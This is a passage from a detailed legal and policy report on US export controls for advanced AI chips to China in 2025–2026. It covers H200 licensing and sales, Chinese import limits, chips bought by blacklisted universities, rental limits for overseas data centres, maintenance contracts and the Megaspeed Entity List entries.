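Sending a replacement chip to China counts as a new export. A chip shipped from the United States would qualify for case-by-case review, but the supplier would need to have it tested and count it towards the cap. Shipping it from a warehouse in Singapore would be a re-export, which BIS reviews with a presumption of denial. Nvidia or its buyer would do better to include spares in the original order, since BIS normally ties the licensed quantity to the purchase order.

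Mondaq lists repairs and replacements done in the United States among the tariff's exemptions, so a failed H200 could probably be returned there for repair without the 25 per cent charge. Sending it back to China would be another export. The exemption would not cover a new chip imported from Taiwan to replace one in Shenzhen.

The case-by-case policy covers "commodities", which the EAR defines to exclude software and technology. An application to send a controlled repair manual or unpublished firmware therefore appears to face a presumption of denial, even if BIS licensed the chip. Software that Nvidia publishes freely is generally outside the EAR.

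Section 740.10 of the EAR contains a general exception to licence requirements for servicing and one-for-one replacement of parts, which might apply in some of these cases. BIS does not mention it in the January rule. A supplier would have to check the exception's limits on 3A090 chips and on the buyer's country before relying on it.

### What BIS approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data on 19 November 2026. Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved nearly 880,000, about a quarter. By May it had approved 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and a combined 47,000 for Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, while the other three received everything they requested. The committee's document does not list which chips these four companies applied for.

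Some of the buyers caused political trouble for BIS because the Pentagon has put them on its list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. It added Tencent in January 2025, before BIS approved the sale, and Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after their approvals. Being on the list does not by itself prohibit exports, because BIS applies its own definition of a military user. But lawmakers can still ask how Nvidia could certify that such a customer had no military use for the chips.

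Another approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing where The New York Times found an empty building. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* relays the investigation and adds that the owners had ties to a private equity firm that the United States had restricted. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front. If they are right, BIS missed the kind of warning signs it expects foundries to notice in their own customers.

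The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the process took more than half a year and that strict conditions applied.

### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia sold no H200s in China for months after Trump's announcement. It had yet to make a sale when David Peters, a Commerce Department official, was asked in Congress about approvals on 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Two days later Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the US government had approved small amounts but they had produced no revenue, according to Ma's *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (2026). On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been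 "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The first revenue came in the quarter that ended in July and was less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre sales, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), or under $890 million. In the quarter to 25 October, licensed sales to China rose to $2.4 billion, about 2.2 per cent of the data centre total. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all licensed Hopper products and that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately.

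The two quarters together brought in less than $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is at most about 110,000 H200s, or one-eighth of the chips that BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. The halt came a day after the U.S. government announced tighter rules on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and a week after Jensen Huang's departure as chief executive put the company's China business under scrutiny. Either event could have influenced the decision, as could the difficulty of getting chips through Chinese customs.

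### Beijing's restrictions

China's government did more than the U.S. licensing process to keep sales small. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were told in January that H200s were not permitted. Officials were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first import approvals, which ByteDance and Tencent received in August. Most of each company's U.S.-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

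By November about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to a Reuters report that Financial Express cites. U.S. export law generally treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already reached the licensed destination. Sending them to a data centre in Malaysia would be a re-export.

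The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the revenue from the two quarters. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales, or the estimate may be too high. Some chips may also have come through other sellers.

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing refused because it wanted technology companies to use domestic processors.

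### Nvidia chips at listed universities

Chinese buyers also obtain Nvidia chips without U.S. licences. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted U.S.-designed chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American research group. Buyers often included the chips in large orders of many products, which made the purchases harder for U.S. regulators to find.

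In November 2026 journalists found similar purchases by universities on the Entity List. One of these universities, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the list since 2001. According to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, the university bought two H200s in October for its management school, paying a little-known Chinese supplier about $123,000.

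In January the university's cybersecurity school also awarded two seven-month contracts to rent access to servers with eight H200s each, for fine-tuning AI models and other training. The contracts gave little information about where the servers were. If they were in China, their chips cannot have come from licensed sales, because Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February.

CNN reported a wider set of purchases on 19 November. It found that at least six listed universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). CNN examined nearly 300 records, according to Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *CNN：至少6所遭美列黑名單中國大學採購輝達晶片*. The records included four H200s for Northwestern Polytechnical, at about $240,000, and one A100 for Harbin Institute of Technology, at about $7,000. CNN could not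 confirm that the sellers had delivered the chips in every case.

Kate Koren, a former U.S. export control official, told CNN that the older A100s might come from stock that entered China before the 2022 controls. That would make the original import lawful, but a later sale to a listed university would still need a licence.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (2026) relays a report that Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, when it was already on the Entity List. A maintenance company that knew of the sale and had no evidence of a licence would risk violating General Prohibition 10 by repairing the server, even if it had proof that the A100s reached China in 2021.

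The quantities are very small compared with the 880,000 chips that BIS approved. Sixteen H200s are enough to adapt an existing AI model or run engineering simulations, but far too few to train a leading model from scratch. The purchases are evidence that U.S. regulators cannot control resale within China, but weaker evidence that listed universities have obtained large amounts of computing power.

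### Competition with Huawei, or more computing power for China?

Kessler defended the January rule by saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang argued that sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on U.S. technology. The reasoning is that developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will lose the income and experience that more customers would bring. This has some historical support, since Chinese firms turned to Ascend and other local products after the United States cut off the best Nvidia chips.

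Opponents in Congress worry that the chips will speed up China's work on weapons design, intelligence analysis and military modernisation. Their case depends heavily on whether H200s replace Ascend chips or add to China's total computing power. Huawei's output is limited by its factories, so if it can sell every chip it makes, imported H200s add to that total without taking sales from Huawei.

If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be almost twice that of the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. The roughly 110,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold would have about a quarter of the 910Cs' combined TPP. These comparisons leave out memory, software and the connections between chips, where Nvidia probably has a further advantage.

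David Sacks, a White House adviser, backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, but within days of the announcement he doubted that the approach would work. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) quotes him as saying, "They're rejecting our chips". The import restrictions that followed support his doubt, because Nvidia cannot win customers whom Beijing steers towards Huawei. Beijing can admit a few thousand H200s at a time for the companies that need them most and keep the rest of the market for Chinese chips.

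## Chinese-owned data centres abroad and the servicing of chips already installed

Chinese companies can use American accelerators without bringing them into China. Some own data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and others rent servers there from local operators. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but for a year from May 2025 sellers could not be sure whether it still enforced this requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS removed that doubt in May 2026 and let operators continue servicing the chips they already had. That November, it restricted rented computing power as well.

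### How the AI Diffusion Rule unsettled an older control

The 2023 control, § 744.23(a)(3), applied to both the stronger chips in ECCN 3A090.a and the weaker ones in 3A090.b. In its last days, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) in January 2025, which required a licence to send .a chips anywhere in the world and added exceptions for favoured destinations.

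The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Tier 3 covered Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Tier 2 covered all countries not in Tier 1 or Tier 3. BIS set a quota of 790 million TPP per country, enough for roughly 50,000 high-end accelerators, and a government could double it by giving the United States certain assurances.

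The AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for .a chips in § 742.6. Because this covered Chinese-owned companies wherever they were, BIS moved the 2023 requirement for those chips out of § 744.23 and into the new one. It left the requirement for .b chips in § 744.23. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Taken literally, the announcement let a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buy the strongest chips without a licence, but the subsidiary still needed a licence for the weaker chips.

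That result made little sense as policy, which was a good reason to distrust the literal reading. But BIS had made the announcement in a press release without amending the regulations, so sellers had to guess which parts of § 742.6 it meant. The uncertainty mattered only in countries where no other licence requirement applied to the chips, such as Malaysia and Singapore.

On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, classed the press release as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The non-enforcement policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), who explain this in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

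NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms Outside China* attributes the opening to the Commerce Department's own announcement and reports that it is unclear how many chips Chinese-owned companies bought abroad in that year. BIS denies that there was a gap in the law, saying that the requirement dated from 2023 and so never depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. Both accounts can be right, since the requirement may have remained law while sellers had reason to think that nobody would enforce it.

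### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the agency still enforces the 2023 licence requirement for .a chips. Sellers therefore need a licence to supply the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued on 17 June, confirms that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing .a chips.

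Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) points out that the 2023 version of the requirement applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of the Chinese headquarters, while § 742.6 has no such condition. A seller deceived by a shell company could therefore be liable. BIS also referred readers to its procedure for self-reporting violations, and some lawyers took this as a hint that it expected companies to review their sales since May 2025.

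Until "further notice from BIS", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced chips already installed. It does not mention replacing chips, so a new H200 sent to replace a failed one needs a licence unless one of the few available exceptions applies.

BIS addresses its permission to data centre operators, so a repair company that works for one has to assume that it also covers contractors. That is reasonable, because an operator could hardly continue servicing its chips without its usual engineers. BIS also does not define "bona fide", as Rosenbaum and Levitt note. A Chinese-owned operator that bought its chips openly in 2025, relying on BIS's announcement, has a strong claim to be bona fide, while one that hid its parent behind a shell company has a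 weak one.

The words "because of this guidance" limit the permission further. The guidance itself does not require an operator to switch off its servers, but the permission does not excuse violations that arise in other ways, such as smuggling. BIS can end the permission at any time.

### The same prohibition, applied differently to Ascend chips

Suppose a workshop in Kuala Lumpur receives two servers. One holds eight Ascend 910B chips, and the other holds eight Nvidia H200s that a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, bought without a licence in August 2025. Under BIS's interpretation of the law, both sets of chips are subject to the EAR and probably connected with a violation, so General Prohibition 10 would forbid the workshop to service either set.

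BIS has told the owner of the H200s that it may continue to have them serviced, and has warned the workshop that servicing the 910Bs risks prosecution. Hogan Lovells read the 2026 permission as a sign that servicing such Nvidia chips would not violate General Prohibition 10. The text of the prohibition contains no basis for treating the two servers differently, so the difference reflects BIS's choice about what to enforce.

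The choice is defensible. Buyers of the Nvidia chips, unlike Ascend buyers, could cite a public BIS statement as a reason to think the purchase was lawful. Suddenly ending servicing would also have disrupted data centres in friendly countries and harmed Nvidia's customers, whereas discouraging foreign customers is part of the purpose of the Ascend restrictions. But a foreign repair firm can predict BIS's attitude better from who designed the chip than from the wording of the regulation.

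To service the 910Bs, the workshop would need confirmation, which probably does not exist, that BIS licensed their production and delivery inside China. To service the H200s, it needs evidence that the owner is a genuine data centre operator and that nobody smuggled the chips or hid the buyer's identity. An invoice from a known distributor and the owner's company records would provide much of that evidence.

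### Renting instead of buying

The May guidance applied to companies that acquire chips and did not restrict Chinese companies from renting time on chips owned by others. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Operators built data centres there to supply computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips were probably smuggled onwards.

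BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 added § 744.24 to address renting. The section requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or the related software and technology, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned.

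An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre exceeds the limit with its 758th H200, or 95 servers of eight chips each. With newer hardware, it exceeds the limit at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or five GB200 racks of 72 chips each. The National Law Review compares the limit with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let one customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new limit is less than half of that and counts all the computing power supplied to Chinese-owned companies, regardless of the year the chips arrived.

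Chips at several sites count together towards the limit if the sites share work through a network. Two linked centres that each rent 400 H200s to Chinese companies supply 12.7 million TPP between them. Holland & Knight report that, in BIS's view, the control also covers a data centre that serves a non-Chinese firm if that firm is training AI models for a Chinese one.

BIS exempts computing power used for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. The systems must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations, so a cluster that also trains a language model would not qualify. The operator must file a report to use this exemption.

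The rule also does not cover servers inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company can rent 1,000 H200s in Virginia without affecting anyone's obligations under § 744.24, although U.S. authorities could more easily see what it was doing there.

#### Checking the customer's customers

Suppliers have to ask whether companies or people in China control a data centre's customers, as well as whether they own them. BIS added control to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, according to the National Law Review. Under the May guidance, a start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and had no Chinese parent might have fallen outside the licence requirement. Now, a supplier who learns that the start-up's Chinese founders still control it has a warning sign to resolve.

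BIS's presumption of knowledge applies if the data centre will not answer. At the time of sale, the supplier must also tell the data centre that any later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission.

That last duty exists because the control continues after delivery. Another National Law Review (2026) article explains that installed chips can require new authorisation if the use of their computing power changes. Suppose an operator in Jakarta buys 2,000 H200s and rents them all to Indonesian banks. If it later rents 800 of them to a Chinese AI company instead, it needs a licence, even though the chips never leave the building. Morrison Foerster add that the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at the time, whether or not they took part in the original sale.

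#### The deadline in February 2027

Operators that were already supplying more than the limit to Chinese-owned companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then may not be enough. BIS will consider applications case by case.

BIS says that operators without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which suggests it would cut off their supplies rather than treat each further day of service as an offence. An operator that could not buy new chips could still run its old ones, but the restriction would matter more each year as those chips failed or became outdated.

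### A reading of the 2023 rule that surprised the industry

The 2023 control applies to chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying, in its explanation of the November rule, that this wording was never limited to chips delivered to such a company. In BIS's view, it also covers chips that a Chinese company bought through others, and chips in a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it uses more than half the computing power.

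On this reading, some rentals that operators thought lawful have broken U.S. law since 2023. BIS wants companies to report their own violations of the requirement.

The claim that BIS had already banned the largest rental arrangements has some support in the text of the 2023 rule, because "for" is a broader word than "to". But the rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), Chinese companies could rent chips abroad under the controls in force before November. The claim also fits poorly with BIS's presentation of its limits on remote access as new restrictions and "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster call the statements about past deployments "contestable". A company accused on this basis could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning.

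The older control and the new one measure different things, so a data centre can be within either, both or neither:

| Data centre | Computing power rented to Chinese companies | § 744.24 (over 12 million TPP) | § 744.23(a)(3), as BIS reads it (over half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H200s, 600 rented to one Chinese company | 9.5 million TPP, 60 per cent | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H200s, 1,000 rented to one Chinese company | 15.8 million TPP, 10 per cent | Yes | No |
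| 2,000 H200s, 1,200 rented to one Chinese company | 19.0 million TPP, 60 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 H200s, 300 rented to one Chinese company | 4.7 million TPP, 30 per cent | No | No |

The reinterpretation raises new doubt about whether firms can legally repair some installed chips, a question the May guidance seemed to have settled. If a supplier broke the law in 2024 by selling chips to a data centre that mainly served a Chinese company, General Prohibition 10 could apply to those chips today. The May permission may not protect repair firms, because it only prevents the May guidance from interrupting service, and this violation would rest on BIS's November explanation. BIS is unlikely to pursue an engineer for repairing such a server while it is still asking operators to come forward. But a firm that knows its customer has reported a violation would be wise to ask whether BIS has allowed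 the servicing to continue.

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires most customers, including those with no connection to China, to have a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS named these countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach unauthorised users. For each application, it will consider U.S. national security, the quality of the country's export controls and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement.

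Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but BIS's summary lists only the five. The difference may arise because the rule restores older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the Emirates are in D:4.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report of the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Microsoft's data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive a replacement server without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian-owned centre needs a licence first. That gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, particularly when a customer wants broken equipment replaced quickly.

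BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status in the U.S. export control system, as well as Entity List entries for the companies involved.

How much the rule restricts will depend on the licences BIS grants. In *Jensen Returns*, Schneider's podcast discussion from November 2026, former Biden official Peter Harrell worried that the administration might keep the rule on paper while giving Nvidia and its cloud partners all the licences they wanted. Chris McGuire agreed, although he considered the new controls a real improvement. The concern is reasonable, because BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips for China itself under its January policy.

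### What changes in a maintenance contract

Suppliers of AI servers typically agree to provide engineers, software updates and replacement parts within a fixed time. After November 2026 they may be able to provide only some of these. Take a Singapore company that maintains the 2,000 H200s in the third row of the table above. The chips are in a Malaysian-owned centre in Johor, which has rented 1,200 of them to a Chinese AI firm since 2025. BIS has not listed either company.

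| Task under the contract | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sending an engineer to diagnose and repair a server | No licence for the labour alone; the May permission probably covers it unless BIS withdraws it |
| Fitting a spare H200 that the centre already owns | Probably no licence, since the chip stays with the same user for the same purpose |
| Sending a replacement H200 from Singapore | Licence needed for Malaysia and under § 744.24 |
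| Delivering a replacement H200 from the contractor's warehouse in Malaysia | The same, because the chip changes hands within Malaysia |
| Taking a faulty H200 to Singapore for repair and returning it | Licence probably needed in each direction |
| Supplying a power unit, fan or cable | Outside the new controls, unless a listed company is involved |
| Sending controlled firmware or unpublished repair data | Licence needed |

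The replacement chips need a licence immediately. The 90-day period lets the operator go on supplying computing power while it seeks permission, but it does not cover new deliveries. No licence exception is available under § 744.24 unless BIS provides one, so the contractor cannot rely on the general exception for one-for-one replacement parts. If the data centre is in one of the five countries and has no Chinese customers, a few exceptions remain, and the contractor's spare may qualify for one.

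Contractors can respond by repairing chips on site where possible and asking operators to keep their own spares. Spares bought lawfully before November are now more valuable, since fitting them probably requires no new transfer. An operator that bought unusually many shortly before the deadline would invite questions about whether the chips were really spares.

The contract should also make the supplier's promise to replace a chip within, say, two days depend on a licence, and require the operator to report changes in who rents the chips. Without those reports, the contractor could send a spare to a centre that crossed the 12-million limit the week before. If it had made proper checks, the contractor would not have "knowledge", but the five-country requirement applies whatever it knew.

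A later change of use can also make repair work unlawful. If the Jakarta operator described earlier moves its chips to the Chinese AI company without a licence, it violates the EAR, and General Prohibition 10 then bars any engineer who knows about the violation from repairing the servers, even though the chips arrived lawfully and the repair work is the same as before. A maintenance firm faces more risk from such a change than from the original sale, because its engineers visit for years and may notice new customers before the chip supplier is told.

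### Megaspeed and an entry without footnote 4

On 23 November 2026, four days after the new rule took effect, BIS announced that it was adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The best known was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner that U.S. authorities had been investigating since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. The others were Megaspeed's owner Swiftdata, four related companies, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

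BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place. All seven entries require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and licence applications face a presumption of denial.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) relays a government statement that investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list the following month. BIS took another 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed entities. Senator Pete Ricketts said the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay to Congress.

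#### "ZERO effect"

McGuire noticed that none of the entries carried a footnote 4 designation, which extends an entry's restrictions to many foreign-made items. BIS had given that designation to Chinese companies it listed over their access to advanced AI chips. Because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, McGuire concluded that the listing "has ZERO effect!", according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

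Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that an ordinary listing applies to Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators even without footnote 4, because the advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h), already makes them subject to the EAR.

The reply is correct on the law, and McGuire's "zero" is an overstatement. His criticism is stronger if it means that the listing adds little for accelerators. As he acknowledged, Megaspeed has needed a licence for them in all three countries since 19 November, regardless of the listing. The listing changed the licence review from case by case to a presumption of denial, but BIS would probably not have approved a company under criminal investigation under either standard.

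The entry adds more for ordinary parts, which matter to anyone maintaining Megaspeed's servers:

| What Megaspeed wants | After the November rule, before the listing | After the listing | What footnote 4 would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new or replacement H200 | Licence, case by case | Licence, presumption of denial | Nothing |
| A U.S.-made fan, cable or power unit (EAR99) | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial | Nothing |
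| A foreign-made network switch or slower chip outside the EAR | No licence | No licence | Licence, if made with the listed U.S. technology |
| An engineer's labour, without parts | No licence | No licence, unless General Prohibition 10 applies | Nothing |

The main gap is in the third row. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed may still be able to buy slower foreign-made AI chips, networking chips and other data centre hardware. A repair firm could keep much of the company's equipment running with Taiwanese or Chinese parts that fall outside the EAR. McGuire thought BIS might have left out footnote 4 by mistake or deliberately chosen a narrower restriction. BIS has not explained which.

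The listing alone does not make it unlawful to service Megaspeed's installed chips. BIS has cited a risk of diversion, whereas for Ascend chips it cited a high probability that a violation had already occurred. But an engineer who finds that some of Megaspeed's servers have gone to an unauthorised user would have to stop work. A contractor also should not assume that BIS counts Megaspeed among its "bona fide operators".

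Malaysia's government may have done more than BIS to interrupt servicing. Its trade ministry said on 24 November that it would advise local data centre operators not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies. Services include the labour that the U.S. listing does not restrict, and servers need a building and power to run. Operators could in principle ignore the advice, but few would want to after BIS had threatened countries that tolerate evasion.

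#### Alibaba's objection

Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. It promised to use every legal avenue to protect its rights. Its objection does not fully answer BIS, which can list a company for a risk of future diversion without proving a past one, but BIS has published little about Apex. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba, a practice that operators and lawyers widely regarded as lawful at the time.

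An Entity List entry alone would not clearly stop Apex from renting computing power, because Apex does not receive the servers it uses. The limit in § 744.24 is more likely to stop it, by restricting the data centres that serve it.

The entry could matter more if a rental arrangement failed. A person familiar with the matter told CNA that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, and that some of those companies' assets secured the payment. If those assets include servers, Apex would need a licence from BIS to take them over, because the change of owner and user would be a transfer to a listed company. BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.
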